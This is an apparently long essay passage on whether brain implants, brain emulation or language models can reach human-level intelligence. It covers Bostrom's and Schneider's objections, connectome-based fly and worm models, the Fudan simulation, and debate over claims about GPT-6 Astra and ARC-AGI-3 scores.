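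A faster link to a computer helps only if the user has more to send. People can speak two or three times as fast as they type, yet few novelists finish two or three times as many books by dictating. Suppose a programmer spends a fifth of her day typing and clicking, and an implant makes this instantaneous. By Amdahl's law, she would work 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. That gain would be valuable to her employer, but she still could not keep pace with a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as she does.

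Musk's supporters could reply, as Engelbart might have, that a much faster link would change how she works. She might try out half-formed ideas on an AI system without putting them into words. This is possible, but the implant would have to detect half-formed ideas, which is much harder than detecting an intention to move a hand.

### Bostrom's case against implants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that healthy people were unlikely to use brain implants widely any time soon. The forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarises the book in diagrams, and readers quote and dispute his reasons in the comments.

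Bostrom begins with the dangers of surgery, which include infection, bleeding, electrodes that move out of place, and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A patient might accept such losses to relieve a severe disability, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify them. The study is weak evidence about augmentation, because these patients had a brain disease and their electrodes were designed to change activity deep in the brain. One reader suggests placing electrodes on the brain's surface, which would be less invasive, but admits that this would also limit what the electrodes could do.

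Bostrom's second argument, which does not depend on the limits of today's surgery, is that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body. The retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is already highly adapted to interpret them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 bits a second by Shannon's measure, or 1/400,000 of what the retina can transmit. The comparison is rough, because the retina transmits an image of the page, not the text. Still, it suggests that reading speed is limited by how fast people can understand words, and that an implant that delivered words faster would not remove this limit.

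Some readers of *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* accept this about incoming information but object that the outgoing channel is far narrower. They are right that Bostrom's figure for the retina is not a reply to Musk, who complains mainly about output. Another reader imagines a device that detects what someone is about to wonder and fetches the answer, which might need only a narrow channel. That would save time, though an assistant that listens to the conversation could do some of this without surgery.

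Bostrom also argues that brains have no common internal code. Computers can exchange files because their programs use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing a concept such as "bridge". That representation depends partly on the person's experience and probably involves activity across large, overlapping groups of neurons. Engineers therefore could not simply copy a thought from one brain into another, or load an encyclopedia into someone's memory.

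This is less of a problem for the senses and for movement, because the parts of the cortex that handle them are in roughly the same place in everyone. The brain might also learn to interpret an unfamiliar signal, as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. Bostrom's best point is his reply that if a brain can learn to understand a new stream of information from electrodes, it could probably learn to understand the same stream as a pattern on a screen or a series of sounds. An implant would have an advantage only if it could supply information to some part of the brain better than the senses can.

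Finally, Bostrom argues that extra information would do little to speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of it. Those parts include almost all of the brain, so upgrading them would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which would amount to artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build that could run it on a computer outside the body and avoid the surgery.

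This conclusion is reasonable if the aim is to produce superintelligence by the easiest route. But a separate intelligent machine will not satisfy someone who wants a better memory of their own. The argument also leaves out partial improvements. An excellent memory helps even a person whose reasoning is ordinary, so an implant can be useful without replacing the whole brain.

### Whether the same person would remain

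The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a problem that would remain even if implants worked perfectly. She imagines someone who buys an internet connection for the retina, then extra circuits for working memory, and keeps adding enhancements for decades, until their abilities so far exceed human ones that they no longer count as human. She doubts that the person who bought the first enhancement would still exist.

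Materialists who think of the mind as a program may naturally say that a person survives as long as the pattern of their mental processing does. Schneider sees two problems with this. First, radical enhancement changes the pattern, and nobody has said how much change a person can survive. Second, a pattern can be copied. If a computer ran a copy of a woman's pattern while she was still alive, the view would seem to imply that both were her, although they could lead separate lives from then on.

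Ordinary life also changes people a great deal. A woman of fifty shares few abilities and beliefs with the child she was at three, but most people think she is the same person. Gradual enhancement might be like growing up, in which case a large change would not by itself make someone a different person. Schneider's doubt is much stronger when the devices replace brain tissue, because if Searle or Seth is right about silicon, the person might lose consciousness as well as identity. The doubt has little force against a device that adds a small ability and leaves the brain as it was.

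Her objection weakens one reason for wanting radical enhancement, though it does not imply that people will refuse it. Someone who hopes to keep pace with AI gains nothing if the enhanced successor is a different person. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, likewise conclude that implants for enhancement raise basic questions about conscious selfhood, as well as problems of privacy and inequality.

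### If AI improves faster than people do

Even a safe and effective implant might come too late to matter. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, says that enhancement would not let people keep up with machines, because the physical limits on information processing are far higher for machines than for any biological cortex. He thinks machines would overtake people sooner with enhancement, since more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favours enhancement, chiefly by genetic engineering, so that more competent people would oversee the transition.

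Amdahl's law shows why a partnership might fall behind. If a person has to do 15 per cent of the work at human speed, the partnership can never be more than about 6.7 times as fast as the person alone, however good the computer becomes. A machine that could also do that 15 per cent would not have this limit. Licklider conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and regarded symbiosis as an interim arrangement. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the period of use might be ten years or 500.

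Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and for some years a good player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner usually adds little. An implant would not have prevented this, because the team's weakness had become the human's judgement, not the speed of communicating it.

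This argument applies to competition, but people also have other reasons to improve their abilities. They still learn languages although software can translate, and someone might want a better memory to follow a difficult book or remember their friends' children. If the purpose is to control AI, a slow human can still be the only one with the authority to approve a decision, although that authority is less useful if they cannot understand what they are approving. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a safer route than AI, but he ended up unsure. He worried that people carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, which a newly designed machine might lack.

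### Does a phone already count?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They ask the reader to compare three ways of deciding whether a shape on a screen fits into a slot:

1. The person rotates the shape in their imagination.
2. The person presses a button that rotates it on the screen.
3. The person uses a neural implant that rotates it as quickly as the computer does.

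Andy Clark and David Chalmers think that a neural implant for rotating shapes would clearly take part in thinking. A button that rotates shapes on a screen does the same job, so they see no good reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull. Tetris players do use a button this way, often turning a shape to find out whether it fits as well as to put it in position. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that choosing the button and turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 milliseconds to turn it mentally.

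The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from the more contentious claim that a person's beliefs can also lie outside the brain. Clark and Chalmers support the second claim with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it.

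Clark and Chalmers count only some sources of information as part of a person's mind. They include Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. He also wrote down each entry because he had accepted it as true, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. A woman who keeps her sister's telephone number in her phone is in much the same position. A web page she has never seen is different, because she has not accepted anything on it.

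An AI assistant falls between these cases. If she uses it to work through a calculation, it resembles the Tetris button, and the processing may count as part of her thinking. But most of its answers are new to her, and if she checks them before she believes them, she is treating it more like a colleague than a memory. Clark and Chalmers allow that even another person could in principle be part of someone's mind, given enough trust and reliance. By that standard, an assistant could be part of hers if she relied on it as automatically as Otto relies on his notebook, though this might be unwise.

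Some critics reply that the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people can read it, whereas the states of Inga's brain have meaning of their own. A functionalist can less easily make this reply, because functionalism defines a belief by what it does. For a functionalist who accepts the argument about Otto, augmentation in Engelbart's broad sense has already happened, but neural augmentation has not, because a phone is not coupled to the nervous system.

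The extended mind thesis supports both sides of the dispute over implants. It implies that thinking done by a chip would be the user's own, but also that moving a device inside the skull achieves nothing by itself. The implant would have to be faster, more reliable or easier to use than a phone by enough to justify the operation.

### Three disagreements about the facts

Much of the dispute turns on three questions that experiments or events could answer:

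1. **How fast can an implant read out what a healthy person wants to communicate?** Musk needs it to be much faster than speech or typing, and he needs people to have more to say than their mouths and fingers can convey. If implants only match a good typist, they will help patients but give healthy users little reason to have surgery.
2. **Does writing information into a healthy brain improve thinking?** Kurzweil expects the cortex to make use of outside computing as if it were more cortex. Bostrom expects the brain to gain little that it could not get from a screen. A fair test would therefore compare an implant with the best external device, and not just with no device at all.
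3. **Which will arrive first, useful augmentation or AI that no longer benefits from a human partner?** If augmentation comes first, it could have a long and productive interim of the kind Licklider hoped for, and augmented people might help to shape the machines that follow. If AI comes first, it might make implants easier to develop, but people would then want them for their own purposes and could no longer expect to keep pace.

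## What attempts to simulate nervous systems have shown

Chalmers's emulation argument assumes that people will be able to copy the workings of a brain, while Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain the necessary model. Attempts to model the nervous systems of small animals provide the most direct evidence about who is right.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces them by reproducing the causes inside the system at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it could not.

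To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, map the connections between neurons in dead tissue, and use both kinds of data to write and run a model.

### Recording a living brain

Recordings show when neurons fire and what makes them fire. Electrodes can time individual impulses to the millisecond, but they usually record only hundreds or a few thousand cells, and inserting them damages tissue. The main alternative is calcium imaging, in which researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. This can record about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but often at only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate impulses a few milliseconds apart.

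Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single neurons, which is the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain recording. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain of a zebrafish larva and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with about 300 neurons. The larva has roughly 100,000 neurons, but it is transparent and researchers can hold it still in a gel. A crawling worm twists and swings its head, which makes its neurons hard to follow. Recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of their neurons, according to Schons (2026) in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

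Mammals are much harder. If each neuron must be measured 200 times a second, as Schons assumes, a mouse's brain requires 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second gives only 20 million, so the rate would have to rise 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a person. Microscopes also cannot image deep inside a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that anyone who models a mammal's brain will have to infer most of its activity from its structure.

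### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

Even rare mistakes matter, because neurons are long. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 slices if it is a millimetre long and each slice is 20 nanometres thick. If the software lost its way only once in 100,000 slices on average, the chance that it would trace the whole axon correctly would be

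(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61

so about four axons in ten would contain an error. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more to correct a mouse neuron.

The position in 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, was as follows:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recordings of single neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half the neurons | complete, from about ten worms |
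| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | complete for a male and a female brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about a million neurons | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | very small areas, in patients | about one cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% |

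The human sample contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully corrected only 104.

The cost of mapping a nervous system has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At that price a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that to map a brain for about a billion dollars, the price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Better software may help a great deal. A Google Research tool called PATHFINDER reportedly lets people correct reconstructions of neurons 84 times as fast, although Zanichelli and colleagues caution that others have yet to confirm this on different data. Schons guesses, with very wide error bars, that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars in the 2030s and a human one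 tens of billions by the late 2040s.

One advantage of mapping over recording is that preserved tissue does not move or die, so a laboratory can take as long as it needs. The obstacles to mapping a human connectome are money, labour and storage, rather than any known physical limit.

### Why a map is not enough

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years, yet no model reproduces its full behaviour, which is evidence against expecting a connectome to yield an emulation. One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and can make a simulated worm zigzag towards a chemical.

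A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how signals travel. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about which chemicals they use or how strongly they act. In a 2023 experiment, researchers used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head (optogenetics) and watched how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

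Schons blames the lack of a good worm model on missing data, and some evidence supports this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study that trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, and their errors shrank steadily as the amount of data grew. If that trend continued, predictions several times as long would require about 30 times as much data, or recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, which laboratories can breed cheaply. Research in the forty years since the first map has shown that wiring alone does not determine behaviour, but it gives much less reason to think that the missing information is unobtainable.

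### One model neuron

To run a model, a computer has to calculate what every neuron does from moment to moment. The simplest common method, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a container that leaks electric charge. Incoming signals raise its voltage, leakage lowers it, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

Let *V* be the voltage above its resting level, *D* the level to which a steady input would eventually raise it, and *τ* the time constant, which measures how slowly the cell responds. Then

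*τ* d*V*/d*t* = *D* − *V*

so a neuron that starts at rest has a voltage of *V*(*t*) = *D*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)). It reaches a threshold *θ* after a time

*T* = *τ* ln[*D*/(*D* − *θ*)]

and then returns to rest and starts again. Suppose the time constant is 20 milliseconds, the input would raise the voltage by 20 millivolts, and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. Then *T* = 20 × ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second. If the input could raise the voltage by only 14 millivolts, the neuron would never fire. If it could raise it by 40, the neuron would fire about 106 times a second, so doubling the input almost triples the rate.

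A computer usually calculates the cell's voltage in small steps. If each step covers one millisecond, the voltage rises each time by a twentieth of the difference between its current value and 20 millivolts. It goes from 0 to 1, then 1.95, then about 2.85, and passes 15 on the 28th step. Each step takes a few arithmetic operations. More realistic models, which track the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane, can need over a thousand operations per millisecond.

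### How much computing a human brain would need

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends mostly on how much detail the model includes, and nobody knows how much is necessary. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of their report, that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Schons associates these figures with very simple model neurons. At 40 operations per millisecond each, 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons would need only about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, a small fraction of the total. Simulating synapses probably accounts for much of the rest, since each neuron has thousands of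 them.

The estimate is rough. For a mouse brain, the full report gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the web summary gives 50 to 100 times as many. Modeling neurons in more detail would also raise the total. Modelers commonly divide each neuron into compartments so that its branches can have different voltages. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Carlsmith for the view that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but they accept that a faithful model might need hundreds.

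If 10¹⁹ operations a second is about right, processing speed is no longer the main obstacle. By the time of the report, the AI company xAI had assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. Memory and the speed of data transfer between chips are tighter limits.

These figures estimate the computing needed to emulate a brain, not to match what it can do. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, including any that are wasteful for the task at hand. Suppose a woman takes five seconds to multiply 17 by 24 in her head. Emulating her brain for those five seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, but an ordinary processor can do the multiplication in one. For conversation or planning the difference is surely much smaller, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the most efficient program for the task.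 An estimate for matching the brain's abilities can therefore be far lower than one for emulating it, and both can be correct.

### A model fly that tastes sugar

The best evidence that a connectome can support useful predictions comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire equation, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 7 millivolts above rest. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the connectome by a constant, and made it positive or negative depending on whether the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits other cells. In this model, a single impulse makes a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160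 excitatory synapses at once.

They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons to see whether the activity would reach MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired in every run, but this was a weak test because Shiu and colleagues had chosen the constant to make MN9 respond strongly to sugar. As a control, they shuffled the connection strengths at random, and MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The comparison slightly favours the real wiring, since they had not adjusted the constant to suit the shuffled versions, but it is good evidence that the particular pattern of connections matters.

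They also tested the model on real flies. Using light, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the flies extended the relevant part of the proboscis:

| | Fly extended it | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model correctly predicted the result for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 per cent. But most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 87 per cent. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did produce the movement and wrongly predicted extension for only one other type.

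The model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that they could test, or 84 per cent without the experiment on the 106 types. It correctly predicted that a certain group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding in real flies.

The model also made correct predictions about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers antennal grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, despite the second group's direct connections, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites what appear to be inhibitory neurons, which may cancel its direct effect.

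Most of the model's failures have plausible explanations. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it cannot represent a neuron that works by suppressing ongoing activity. It also leaves out neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that can change how whole circuits respond. One neuron that the model wrongly treated as unimportant for feeding seems to rely on neuropeptides.

These results suggest that a model of a brain can be useful without describing all the brain's chemistry. Simple equations and a wiring map were enough to predict parts of two short reflexes. But these reflexes are a small sample of what a fly does, and Shiu and colleagues say the absolute firing rates in their model are unlikely to be accurate.

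### A human-sized model with guessed wiring

Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated a network as large as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports simulating 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, the type of chip also used to train AI systems. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the program updated every neuron once per simulated millisecond, as in the worked example.

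The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons says the longest run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take almost ten hours at the slowest rate. Most of the delay came from sending messages between chips, not from the arithmetic.

The wiring is the more serious limitation. Nobody has mapped a complete human connectome, so the researchers estimated which neurons connect to which from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI shows the routes of large bundles of fibres but cannot show individual synapses. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons says is five to ten times too few.

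The Fudan run shows that existing computers can update a network of this size. It gives almost no information about whether the right network would think, because 86 billion model neurons connected at random would place similar demands on the hardware.

### A virtual fly and a digital sphinx

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The brain was mainly the 2024 model, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works for Eon. The company added published models of the fly's visual system and its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed information from the body to the brain and back.

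The brain model controlled the virtual fly's legs indirectly, through descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, and Eon used a handful. Activity in one pair meant "turn", and activity in another neuron meant "go faster". Separate programs, which had learned to imitate real flies, converted these commands into steps. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the movement. They describe the visual input as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

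The video therefore cannot show how much of the behaviour came from the connectome. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu agrees that the virtual fly is not a full copy and says he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

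Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same point with an experiment. They connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly:

1. The virtual fly's body had 148 sensors that reported the angles and movements of its legs and body. The program fed their signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a fixed, random mixture.
2. Activity spread through a model of the worm's 302 neurons, whose connection strengths came from its connectome and never changed.
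3. An artificial neural network, called a decoder, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 joint motors in the fly's legs.
4. The decoder learned by trial and error, and training rewarded it for matching recordings of real flies.

A simulated fly body controlled by a model of a worm's nervous system walked very realistically, although nothing in the worm's wiring could have evolved to control a fly's walk. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole body.

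A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Walking is rhythmic, and each leg has to swing at a different point in the cycle. Suppose a network contains just two rhythmic signals, sin *ωt* and cos *ωt*. Then a leg movement of any size *A* and any timing *φ* is a weighted sum of the two:

*A* sin(*ωt* + *φ*) = (*A* cos *φ*) sin *ωt* + (*A* sin *φ*) cos *ωt*

A decoder that learns six pairs of weights can use two signals from any source to make six legs step in any order. In the digital sphinx, the moving legs sent a rhythm back into the worm's neurons, so the decoder had plenty of rhythmic signals to use.

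Brunton and colleagues claim that a randomly connected network would have done just as well. That is plausible, but their reviewers pointed out that they had not tested it. One reviewer also objected that they had called the model scientifically meaningless. Worms crawl rhythmically too, and the decoder may have exploited a rhythm that the worm's circuits really produce. Another behaviour, such as navigating by sight, might have been much harder to produce from a worm's wiring.

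Despite these objections, lifelike behaviour is still not evidence that a brain model is accurate. Even if the decoder did use the worm's natural rhythm, the model is still wrong about what controls a fly's legs, and the error does not show in its walk because the trained part can compensate for a wrong brain. The 2024 fly model had no trained part between its sensory neurons and MN9 to compensate in this way, so when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring, the response almost always disappeared.

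Intelligence is a matter of performance, so behaviour can still be good evidence of it. But the digital sphinx was trained on one activity, and matching recordings of a walk falls far short of coping with whatever a fly might meet. Anyone who hopes that a model of a human brain will be as capable as a person needs either to reproduce the brain's internal workings accurately or to test the model on many tasks it was never trained to do.

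### Models that cannot form memories

In the 2024 fly model, the strength of every connection is fixed. A real fly can learn to avoid an odour after smelling it and receiving an electric shock, but simulating those events in the model, even repeatedly, would not change its connections.

A fixed network with loops, like those of McCulloch and Pitts, can still hold information for a while. But neuroscientists think that lasting memories depend on long-term changes in synapses, including the growth of new connections and the loss of old ones.

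One common model of this process is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. The synapse from neuron A to neuron B strengthens if A fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before B, and weakens if A fires just after B. A programmer can add this rule to a model in a few lines of code, but real synapses do not follow it exactly, because the effect also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. In a fly, dopamine also helps determine what the animal learns, but Shiu and colleagues had to treat the neurons that release it as ordinary excitatory ones.

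A connectome records how an animal's neurons were connected when it died, but it cannot show the rules by which experience changes those connections. To discover the rules, researchers have to observe synapses before and after an experience, often over hours or days, which is difficult in a living brain.

The computing estimates have the same gap. Zanichelli and colleagues based theirs on two kinds of model, neither of which includes the lasting changes needed to form new memories. The more detailed one does include changes in synapses, but these fade within seconds. An emulated person with this limitation might talk sensibly for a few minutes, using what they knew when their brain was scanned. They could not learn a new colleague's name or keep a firm's accounts for a month, so they would fall short of human-level intelligence. Adding long-term learning would require more computing and memory,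 but how much more depends on learning rules that nobody has fully worked out.

### The test that would settle the point

A convincing test would use an animal small enough to map completely, such as a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva. Researchers at Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus have already recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva while it responded to stimuli, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They were still correcting the wiring map when Schons wrote, and he expected it to be ready in 2026. They have also published a benchmark, ZAPBench, which tests how well a model can predict 30 seconds of the fish's brain activity from the preceding 10.

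Predicting activity is a useful start, but a program could do it by learning statistical patterns, without representing what causes them. A stronger test would have several parts:

- **New situations.** Researchers would finish the model, then ask it to predict how animals will behave in circumstances that played no part in building it.
- **Interference.** They would switch particular neurons on or off in the model and in living animals, and compare the effects.
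- **Learning.** They would give the model and the animals the same training, such as an odour followed by a shock, and check whether both learn at a similar rate and remember for a similar time.
- **Controls.** They would repeat everything with shuffled wiring and with a random network, and allow each the same amount of training as the real connectome.

The model would pass if it differed from real flies by no more than they differ from one another, and if the controls failed.

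No model has passed such a test. If one did, it would show that people can obtain an adequate model of at least one brain that learns, which Landgrebe and Smith say is impossible. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so cost might still prevent anyone from doing the same for a human brain. If models kept failing even after researchers had mapped the wiring, recorded nearly every neuron and measured how the synapses change, Chirimuuta's suspicion that brains depend on the fine chemistry of their cells would look much more plausible.

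## How close AI systems have come to human-level intelligence

Engineers can try to build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Language models learn from text and from practice on problems, and their designers borrowed little from neuroscience beyond the idea of a network of simple units. If one of these systems performs as well as people do, human-level machines are possible even if no one ever emulates a brain.

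Some people say AI has already reached human-level intelligence. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

### The argument from behaviour

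Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego had already made the claim more carefully in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argue that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or outperform people. No person is perfect or masters every field, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

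Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands tax law. People infer it from what she says and the problems she solves, and they grow more confident as her successes add up. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines. Johnson, who described the essay for the university, sets out its three tiers of evidence:

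| Tier | What counts as evidence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people do |

The evidence for the lowest tier is strong. Researchers at the same university reported in March 2025 that interrogators in an experiment judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human. Turing had predicted that a machine would fool interrogators only about 30 per cent of the time.

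Chen and colleagues also reply to a series of objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes many of these replies, and several philosophers criticise them in the comments.

One objection is that language models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner replies that a general intelligence may need to form new goals when circumstances change. He has a point even if intelligence is purely a matter of performance, because many human tasks require someone to notice what needs doing. A bookkeeper, for example, is expected to check whether a supplier has raised its prices without being asked.

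Another objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that people would still call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story finds this inconsistent, because their definition refers to the tasks that people can do, some of which involve movement, yet they dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. He is right that they need to say which tasks count. Hawking is also an imperfect comparison, because he had years of ordinary bodily experience before he became ill.

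A third exchange concerns the false statements that language models sometimes make confidently. Chen and colleagues note that people misremember things too. But one commenter points out that a professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are hard to predict. This matters in practice because an employer can check just the professor's work on her weak subjects but would have to check everything the model wrote.

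### Are people and language models comparable black boxes?

In a reply later published in Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. But engineers designed language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. On this view, establishing that a machine is intelligent would require showing that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

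A materialist would find that standard hard to accept. If the mind is physical, a completed neuroscience would fully explain a person's behaviour in terms of neurons, and nobody would conclude that the person had never been intelligent. A system can therefore be intelligent even if we can explain how it works. "It predicts the next token" also explains little, because it describes the task the designers set but not how the network arrives at a correct proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

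In the *Daily Nous* discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the related criticism that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This would not trouble someone who defines human-level intelligence by performance. But Maudlin also argues that how a system came about is relevant evidence. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but ought to look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations.

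Language models' test results call for caution because the models have trained on a large share of everything people have written. A student who answers a hard question correctly has probably worked it out, but a model's training data may have included the answer. The natural remedy is to test models on problems written after they were trained.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems with small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to try actions, watch what changes, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people can solve every game and that the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out. In July, the foundation measured 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

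In September the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. It tested the same model both times but connected it to the games through different software, known as a harness. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The other, a provider adapter, preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all played under the same conditions. The higher score is arguably better for comparing it with people, who also remember their recent thoughts. AGI Society adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, so it was not winning by trying every possible action. The foundation says that a near-perfect score does not prove that a system is generally intelligent.

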